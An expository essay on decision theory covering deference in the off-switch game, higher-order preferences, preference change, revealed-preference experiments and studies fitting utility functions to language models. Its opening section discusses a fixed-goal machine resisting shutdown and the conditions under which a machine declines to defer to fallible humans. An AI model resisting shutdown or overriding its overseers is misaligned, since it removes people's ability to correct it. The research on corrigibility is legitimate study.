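### Acting for someone whose utility you don't know

An agent may also have to act on someone else's utility function. If a machine built to serve a human has a fixed goal, it has a reason to stop anyone switching it off because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a machine that instead aims to maximise the human's utility without knowing the human's utility function. In their off-switch game, the machine can carry out a plan at once, do nothing, or defer to the human,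 who then either allows the plan or switches the machine off.

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 0.6 chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which it is and always chooses correctly, she will stop the plan whenever it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, and it is the same reason you had for trying job A.

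Benavoli and colleagues model a human who, like real people, can make mistakes. She first compares some options for the machine, which learns about her utility from her choices. She is more likely to choose wrongly when two options are close in utility. Their proof, which first appeared in an earlier paper, covers four cases.

| | Machine has no uncertainty about her utility | Machine is uncertain about her utility |
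|---|---|---|
| Human always chooses correctly | Deferring is as good as the better of acting and doing nothing | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes chooses wrongly | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected utility is at least as high as that of acting and of doing nothing |

In the bottom left entry, the machine is sure which of two options is better, so asking a fallible human only adds a chance of getting the worse one. The machine must therefore be uncertain to defer to fallible people, but uncertainty isn't enough. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if p is the machine's probability that the plan is good, it defers when p is between e and 1 − e. This means it defers only while its own best guess is more likely to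 be wrong than the human's choice. As it learns more about her, it has less reason to defer.

A machine that makes a single best guess about her utility, without representing how wrong the guess might be, will not defer either, even if its certainty is unjustified. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 imperfect comparisons. The version with a single best guess never deferred, while versions that represented their uncertainty did. Rough approximations led to much the same decisions as a more exact calculation.

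Deference can also fail for other reasons. If consulting the human reduces utility, a machine with no uncertainty won't consult even a human who never errs, and an uncertain one will do so only if the expected benefit makes up for the loss. That benefit is 4 in the example with the perfect human. Forcing people to choose between options they find incomparable also weakens the machine's reason to defer, because it makes people look error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge an objection by Garber and colleagues that the guarantees fail if the human and the machine have different beliefs about the world. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks that a bridge is open may reject a detour that would get her home sooner.

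For direct orders to shut down, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule that does not depend on uncertainty. The machine ranks options first by whether they comply with the order, and uses success at its task only to break ties. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, since no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobedience. A large fixed bonus for complying would not guarantee compliance, because the combined value of unfinished tasks could exceed it. They warn that the same structure is much harder to apply to a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that put this rule first might refuse to drive.

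## Can an agent have preferences about its own preferences?

An agent may know exactly what it prefers and still wish it preferred something else. Harry Frankfurt drew philosophers' attention to such cases in 1971, when he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. An unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants not to want it. You can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, but not want to take the drug.

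Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. The online post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who writes that wantons "want — but they do not care what they want". A simple utility maximiser looks like a wanton, because it ranks outcomes but never evaluates the ranking.

### The smoker in Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) describes a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. This is not a contradiction, because her two preferences are about different things. In Jeffrey's theory agents rank events, and "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is an event too. According to Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, Jeffrey introduced a connective, "Pref", that joins two sentences to make a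 new one. The new sentence can then stand on either side of another "Pref":

smoke Pref abstain
(abstain Pref smoke) Pref (smoke Pref abstain).

Suppose the smoker thinks that this evening could go in three ways.

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| I prefer smoking, and I smoke | 0.76 | 5 |
| I prefer smoking, but I go without | 0.19 | 0 |
| I prefer abstaining, and I go without | 0.05 | 10 |

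Jeffrey's equation gives smoking a desirability of 5. Abstaining gets (0.19 × 0 + 0.05 × 10)/0.24, or about 2.1, because she would probably spend the evening craving a cigarette. "I prefer smoking" gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and "I prefer abstaining" gets 10. A single desirability function therefore represents both her preference for smoking and her preference to prefer abstaining.

If her only choice is whether to smoke tonight, smoking has the higher utility on these numbers, despite her second-order preference. That preference matters when she can change her craving. Suppose a treatment lowers her utility by 1 and has a 0.3 chance of making her prefer abstaining. Her expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 4.8 with the treatment, compared with 4 if she skips it and goes on preferring to smoke, so she should take it. If resisting tonight would itself weaken the craving, she should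 include that effect too.

The example works only because abstaining is better for her when she doesn't crave a cigarette than when she does. If smoking were worth 5 and abstaining 2 whatever she preferred, "I prefer smoking" would be worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 and "I prefer abstaining" only 2. She would then be glad to prefer smoking, since people who prefer it usually smoke. So Jeffrey's theory can describe a smoker who hates the craving, but it is less suited to one who ranks smoking first and yet thinks it isn't worth wanting.

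Sören Halldén proposed in 1980 that a preference is worth more to you the further apart its two objects are in utility. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) describes his thought experiment about a patient who likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, then petrol. Brain surgery will make the patient indifferent either between the two juices or between water and petrol. The patient would rather keep the preference for water over petrol. Halldén's rule has the same limitation as the last one. It measures the value of your preferences by your own utilities, so it could never lead you to want the opposite of a preference you have.

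### Ranking the rankings

Many of the preferences that people wish they had are moral ones. In 1955 John Harsanyi proposed that each person has two rankings, one of subjective preferences, which they actually have, and one of ethical preferences, which they express when they judge impartially. A landlord might judge impartially that a tax on rents would be best for the town, but want to vote against it for his own sake. Sen welcomed the distinction but objected that it gives the landlord no way to choose when his two rankings conflict, as *Amartya Sen's commitments* explains.

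Sen proposed adding a meta-ranking, which ranks the preference rankings themselves. For example, someone who prefers lamb to lentils may wish they liked vegetarian food more. Their meta-ranking places a ranking with lentils above lamb higher than their own. In 1974 Sen applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets out the three rankings that Sen compared.

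| Ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only I defect | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
| Assurance | Both cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect |

Two players with the selfish ranking both defect. Players with the assurance ranking want to cooperate if the other player does and to defect otherwise, so two of them will cooperate if each is sure the other will. Players with the other-regarding ranking want to cooperate whatever the other player does. A moral meta-ranking could put the other-regarding ranking at the top and the selfish one at the bottom.

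Suppose both players have the selfish ranking but act as if they had the other-regarding one, or as if they had the assurance ranking and trusted each other. Both then cooperate, and each gets their second-best outcome by the selfish ranking instead of their third-best. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 3 instead of 1. Unlike players who give weight to each other's money, these players still have selfish preferences, and they satisfy those preferences better because neither acts on them.

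This gives selfish people a reason to want everyone to act morally but doesn't give any one of them a reason to start. If you act as if you had the other-regarding ranking, a selfish opponent will defect and you will get your worst outcome. If your opponent will cooperate anyway, you do better by defecting. Sen concluded that people should encourage one another to have moral preferences, or to act as if they did. Macintosh also objects that someone who ranks outcomes selfishly and acts morally is "conflicted, not moral". Sen could answer that one ranking describes what is good for the person and the other describes how they should act. But a meta-ranking only orders the rankings, so we still need a reason to act on the one at the top.

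### Why should the higher preference win?

In 1975 Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires. If a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one, the second desire adds to her conflict but gives her no reason to favour it over the first. Alfred Mele argued that self-control need not involve second-order desires. Ji cites Mele's example of a person who resists a piece of cake, which may be just a compromise between two first-order desires.

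Frankfurt's account seems right about the unwilling addict, but perhaps we side with her second-order desire because we think that it is good for her to give up heroin. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes that she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. But a man who was brought up to despise refugees might feel sympathy for them and wish that the sympathy would go away. Few of us would say that his true self is the part that wants to stop caring.

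There may also be a regress if a desire has authority only when a higher-order desire approves of it. The smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes would then need approval from a third-order desire, which would need approval from a fourth-order one, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a person can identify decisively with one of their desires, after which the question of further approval no longer arises. But it is hard to say what this identification is, if not another desire, or why it should have authority.

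Stanovich accepts that the levels could go on without end, but he thinks most people can manage only about three. In his example, John prefers to smoke but would prefer to prefer not to. If his third-order judgement supports the wish to change, he has more reason to join a programme for quitting. If he instead prefers smoking to having that wish, the wish may fade. Stanovich compares the process to repairing a boat at sea, where sailors must stand on some planks while they replace others. On this view no level is the foundation, and a higher-order judgement may itself need to be revised.

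Watson's own solution was to distinguish what people value from what they merely desire. The smoker can judge that smoking is not worth doing, and this judgement is about smoking rather than her desire for it. This avoids the regress, but it requires an account of how valuing something differs from desiring it more strongly or calmly. The distinction also removes much of the need for higher-order preferences, since the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving follows from what she thinks of smoking.

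Ji argues that second-order preferences can still make a distinctive difference to behaviour. In his model, what you value about a choice is what it shows about your preferences, so the same choice can be worth more on some menus than on others. The value of choosing x from menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v measures how good each option is by the ranking you think you ought to have, and r(A) is the option that serves as your point of comparison. Suppose a man must divide money between himself and a stranger. He thinks that he ought to be fair but expects himself to be selfish. If a fair split has a v of 8 and a selfish one a v of 2, and he compares himself with the selfish person he expects to be, then choosing the fair split is worth 8 − 2 = 6. Now add a third split that gives both people more money than either of the others, with a v of 10. It is the obvious choice for a fair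 person and for a selfish one, so it becomes the point of comparison, and choosing it is worth 10 − 10 = 0. If he cares enough about what his choices show, he will want to remove the best outcome from the menu.

But on any single menu, v(r(A)) is the same for every option, so he ranks the options exactly as someone with v as a first-order utility function would. This partly supports Watson, because nobody could detect the smoker's second-order preference from her choice between smoking and abstaining. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, shows how choices across many menus could distinguish a second-order preference from a preference for outcomes. The theory also covers preferences about other people's preferences, as when a wife wants her husband to want to wash the dishes, not just to wash them.

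### When would other preferences serve you better?

An agent may have a reason to change its preferences even if it sees nothing wrong with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, others will not cooperate with a player they know to be selfish. David Gauthier argued that such a player should become a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. When two constrained maximisers recognise each other, they cooperate and get 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected.

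Whether this benefits an agent depends on how well people can recognise one another's dispositions. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest always defect. When two constrained maximisers meet, they have a 0.8 chance of recognising each other and cooperating; otherwise, both defect. The average payoffs then depend on how often constrained maximisers mistake a defector for another constrained maximiser.

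| Chance of mistaking a defector | Constrained maximiser | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

In the last row, constrained maximisers cannot tell the two types apart at all, and they would be better off defecting.

Macintosh objects that the disposition to cooperate stops being useful once the other player has chosen, because you would then do better by dropping it and defecting. Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition you benefit from adopting, but by then you would benefit from adopting a disposition to defect. If you cannot drop the old disposition, you will cooperate, but only because you are forced to.

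Macintosh's solution is to change the preferences too. If having different preferences would better satisfy an agent's present ones, the agent should adopt the new ones and then act on them. It maximises both when it changes its preferences and when it cooperates, so it never has to act against a preference. The new preference can't be to cooperate only if the other player prefers to cooperate, because if both players had it, each one's preference would depend on the other's. Macintosh therefore gives the agent a preference for cooperating with anyone whose choices rest on the same basis as its own, and for defecting against people who always cooperate or always defect. The agent has hardly become moral, since it exploits people who always cooperate.

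People may not be able to choose their preferences like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like useless accessories so that he can sell them. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all the accessories. He remembers why he came to like them, and turns them down. Millgram concludes that he never really wanted them. Macintosh adds that if you give up a preference in order to get what you preferred, you may no longer want it when you get it.

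Evolution could produce useful preferences without anyone choosing them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study a game in which each player's effort helps the other. For example, let a player who makes effort a, while the other makes effort b, get a fitness payoff of

a × (30 + b/2 − a).

Fitness determines which players leave descendants, but each player maximises a utility function that may also give some weight to the other's payoff.

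| | First player's effort | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are selfish | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Only the first is altruistic (weight 1/3), and the second knows it | 21.8 | 401.7 | 418.4 |
| Only the first is altruistic, and the second thinks both are selfish | 21.7 | 397.2 | 416.7 |
| Both are altruistic, and both know it | 22.5 | 421.9 | 421.9 |

Altruism increases the altruist's own payoff if the other player knows about it, because the other player expects more effort and works harder in response. Hidden altruism only lowers the altruist's payoff. In earlier work, Alex Possajennikov showed that when all players maximise and can see each other's utility functions, evolution leads to a weight of κ/(2 − κ), where κ measures how much one player's effort helps the other. In this example κ is 1/2, so the weight is 1/3. If effort harms the other player and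 κ is −1/2, the weight is −1/5. Players then become spiteful, and both get less than if they were selfish.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add players who always make the same effort, whatever the other player's preferences. Nobody can influence such players by being known as altruistic or spiteful, and they don't have to work out a best response. If thinking reduces a player's payoff at all and there is only one game to play, the only stable strategy is to make the effort that two selfish players would make.

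A player of this kind may need a separate rule for each game, whereas a maximiser can use one utility function for all of them. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that maximisers with altruistic or spiteful preferences took over when the penalty for each extra rule was large enough and the effects of effort were strong enough. When the two games were almost the same, or one was very rare, players with a single fixed action won. For maximisers to take over, the penalty for a rule had to be much larger than the penalty for maximising, which DiGiovanni and colleagues admit might look unrealistic. They also assume that players know each other's utility functions, although a player would often gain by faking its own.

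### Preferences that change over time

People's preferences also change without any plan. Some economists explain apparent changes of taste as responses to new prices or information, but this is hard to believe of a child who grows up and loses interest in toys. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* points out that people identify with some of these changes, so we should not treat them all as mistakes.

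A change in preferences is sometimes predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. Suppose this person divides the value of each apple by 1 + 2d, where d is the number of days until it arrives. One apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 2/3. One apple in 50 days is worth 1/101, or about 0.010, and two in 51 days are worth 2/103, or about 0.019. But when day 50 comes, the person will prefer one apple that day to two the next. The standard economic model rules out this reversal by reducing an apple's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. An agent who foresees the reversal may want to commit its later self to waiting, although the later self would want to be free to take the single apple.

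John Rawls thought that a rational person cares equally about all parts of their life, and so doesn't value a benefit differently merely because of when it comes. Derek Parfit replied that a person is like a series of overlapping selves, connected to varying degrees by memory, character and interests. If he is right, giving less weight to what you will want in forty years may be no more irrational than giving less weight to what someone else wants.

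Richard Pettigrew proposes that you should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of your past, present and future selves. In one of his examples, Aneri can train either as a police officer or as a conservation officer. She now values independence, but police work would teach her to value conformity. Suppose the two careers have these utilities:

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 10 | 2 |
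| Present self | 3 | 8 |
| Future self, after taking that job | 9 | 6 |

If she gives weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to her past, present and future selves, conservation is worth more than police work, at 6.6 to 6.1. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, police work is worth more, at 7.3 to 6.2. A simple utility maximiser would give all the weight to its present self and choose conservation. It could still care about its future self's satisfaction, but only as one more fact about the world.

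Pettigrew's proposal requires a common scale for Aneri's different selves, just as we needed one to compare two people. It is also less obvious why her past self should count, since that self can no longer enjoy anything, though it may have made sacrifices for a career she is now thinking of giving up. And if future selves count, a job could score higher because it would make Aneri easier to please. Macintosh's rule would have her become easier to please only if that served what she wants now, whereas Pettigrew's counts the satisfaction of the person she would become in favour of the change, even if her present self would hate to become that person.

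## How well do people and language models fit the model?

Allais chose his lotteries to tempt people into breaking an axiom, so their answers don't show how well a utility function describes their other choices. Economists can test this by varying prices and observing what people buy, without asking about their preferences or assuming a particular form for the utility function.

### A test of choices from budgets

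Suppose a woman has $12 a week to spend on coffee and tea, and the prices change from one week to the next.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 coffees, 2 teas | $9 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 5 teas | $9 |

In week 1 she could have bought her week 2 basket and had $3 left for more drinks. If she was maximising a utility function that increases with every extra cup, the week 1 basket must have the higher utility. But in week 2 she could have bought her week 1 basket and had $3 left, so the week 2 basket must have the higher utility. No such function can fit her choices in both weeks.

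The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such patterns. If you buy basket x when you could have afforded basket y, you reveal that you like x at least as much as y. The axiom requires that if a chain of such choices leads from x to y, you never buy y when x would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets obeys this axiom if and only if all the choices fit a single utility function that increases with every good.

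Afriat also proposed scoring choices that break the axiom by how far we must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. The woman's choices no longer conflict if we treat her weekly budget as $9 instead of $12, so she scores 9/12, or 0.75. Consistent choices score 1.

A perfect score may mean very little. If one week's budget covers everything she could buy in the other week and more, she cannot break the axiom as long as she spends all her money, so experimenters need many budgets that cross. A low score is also ambiguous, because the woman may have started to like coffee less between the two weeks, or she may be unable to rank the baskets and just pick one. With only two goods, every violation includes a direct reversal like hers, so the test cannot distinguish cyclic preferences from incomplete ones. With three goods, a person's choices can form a longer cycle without any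 direct reversal, which is better evidence of intransitivity.

### Investing and giving

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this kind of test with 1,182 Dutch households. Each participant chose 25 times how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to. A computer drew a new budget at random each time, so blue tokens sometimes cost more than red ones and sometimes less.

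Scores varied widely between and within social groups. On average, men were more consistent than women, and younger people were more consistent than older people, as Choi and colleagues reported in an earlier version. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth than others with similar incomes, education and families. Adjusting for past income, risk tolerance and personality made little difference. Perhaps inconsistent people waste money, but some other trait may make people both consistent and good at saving.

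Even in this experiment, somebody could score 1 and choose badly. If a man put every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds, a utility function that counts only blue tokens would fit his choices perfectly. But whenever red tokens were cheaper, he could have had the same chance of a bigger prize by putting everything in red. People with Buchak's attitude to risk would also score 1, so a high score is not evidence for expected utility in particular.

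The same method works for generosity. In an ordinary dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 people play a version in which the price of giving changed. A token might be worth one point if kept but three if given away, or the reverse. Over 98 per cent of the subjects made choices that fit a utility function, if we ignore very small violations. The test was easier to pass than the Dutch one because the subjects made far fewer decisions.

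This result is evidence that giving money away is compatible with utility maximisation. Most givers seem to weigh their own payoff against another person's consistently. But the test cannot distinguish what Sen calls sympathy from what he calls commitment, because someone who enjoys the other player's good fortune and someone who splits everything equally out of duty can both get a perfect score. The recipient also makes no choices, so nobody can reward kindness or punish spite.

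### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

When Savage found that his answers to Allais's questions broke the independence axiom, he changed them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people do the same. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six axioms written as rules about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves. If a participant had chosen A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would choose A over C. On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each axiom. Only about 10 per cent accepted each of six deliberately absurd rules, such as one that would choose C over A.

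Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier experimenters had used to provoke violations. Among those who had accepted the rule in question, 43 per cent broke transitivity and 75 per cent broke independence. People who had accepted a rule broke it no less often than people who had declined it. The rates were 30 and 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. For example, suppose you can have a 20 per cent chance of $10 or a 40 per cent chance of $6, and you choose the $6 lottery. Then somebody adds a 20 per cent chance of $7, and you switch to the $10 lottery. The $7 lottery is worse than the $10 one, so it is hard to see why adding it should matter. People who saw such a conflict could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. They changed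 their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. They asked whether people revised their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit an absurd rule that they had also accepted. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell whether people were just giving in to whatever rule was on the screen. The difference was clear only for transitivity and for the rule about irrelevant extra options. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment had already found no difference for independence, as people brought 31 per cent of their choices into line whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also tested the rule about irrelevant options in a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which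 confirmed the original findings but with smaller effects.

There is fair evidence that many people regard their violations of transitivity as mistakes, but little evidence that they think the same about independence, the axiom that Buchak's theory gives up. The comparison is imprecise because so few people accepted an absurd rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when someone points it out. But they also cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating independence after hearing Savage's arguments for it, perhaps because they disagreed with him.

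### Letting people decline to choose

An experiment that requires an answer to every question cannot show directly that someone has no preference. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let participants choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance.

Bets with unknown odds can reveal incomplete preferences. Suppose a bag contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you can either bet on drawing red or take a bet for the same prize with a known chance of winning. If you would toss a coin to choose between the bets when the known chance is 40 per cent, and still would at 45 or 50 per cent, the small-improvement argument suggests that you are not indifferent between them.

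Another possible explanation is that someone who dislikes unknown odds has complete preferences and tosses the coin as a hedge, because it makes the result depend less on what is in the bag. In a first experiment, about half the participants made choices that fit no standard model with complete preferences unless it allows for this kind of hedging. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to separate the two explanations, and about half the participants behaved as if their preferences were incomplete. Roughly, they ranked one bet above another only if it looked better on every probability they took seriously. Choice mistakes and distorted probabilities did not explain the pattern, which also persisted when the prize for the uncertain bet changed.

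*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a newer method. It identifies the choices that a wide range of models with complete preferences would allow, and treats any other choice as a sign that the person cannot rank the options. Choices that conflicted with expected utility often fell outside what these models allow. Indifference, a wish to hedge and an inability to rank the options all led people in the experiments to randomise.

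### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers have recently started to measure the preferences of language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to choose one outcome from each pair by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

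They then assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the same function as in the earlier formula for forced choices. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. After fitting these numbers to some of a model's answers, they checked how well the numbers predicted the rest.

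The predictions were better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. In more capable models, the fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time. Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the answers of each of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. It reports that these rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

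### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had much the same utilities when they translated the questions, added typing errors or renamed the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found similar stability when twelve models chose between investments. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option on the list, or adding a clearly worse one, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, though this could reverse a choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

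Comparisons between similar things may therefore be a harder test than comparisons between miscellaneous ones. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare every pair in sets of 50 items. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Even when the wording and order stayed the same, random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better. This need not mean that the models contain rival sets of values. Some models' answers about the half-lives of isotopes also fitted several rankings, even though those questions have correct answers.

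*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether fitted preferences extend to new cases. It uses 100 series of outcomes that change step by step, such as the number of people saved rising from ten to a hundred. With each step up, a model with coherent values should choose the outcome over unrelated ones more often. The results cast doubt on whether current models have coherent values.

### One ranking, or a habit?

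When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it chose whichever was listed as option A. It chose the car over $1,000, and it chose $10,000 over the car, regardless of the order. They concluded that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders counts these choices as an even split, which made the utility functions fit much better.

The model would also split its answers evenly if it could not rank the money against the car. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the small-improvement test to distinguish this from indifference. If GPT-4o still picked A when the money rose to $3,500, it would not be indifferent. The sums in the example are too far apart to tell the two cases apart. Few of the 500 outcomes are slight improvements on one another, so a utility function could predict most of the answers even if the model had many gaps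 in its preferences.

Some habits would also make this test misleading. A model that cannot rank what is good for people against what is good for animals, but always chooses what is good for people when forced to choose, will look like a perfect utility maximiser, like the person described earlier who used the same weights every time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that a person's forced answer may deserve less moral weight if they were torn than if they were decided, although the two answers look identical.

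Allowing neutral answers can change the results. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared 11 countries and found such a hierarchy when the model had to take a side. When the scale included "No preference", the model gave that answer for every pair. The hierarchy may still be real, since the model may have learned to call all lives equal whatever it would do in practice. But a definite answer is also weak evidence of a preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models descriptions of preferences that left some pairs unranked. On one task, the models got every answerable comparison right but almost never identified the comparisons that had no answer.

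*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed them to answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's answers were neutral. The remaining answers were more informative than forced ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the correlation between its value rankings and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once it could decline to compare values. This suggests that the model has some firm priorities, and that forcing it to rank everything obscured them.
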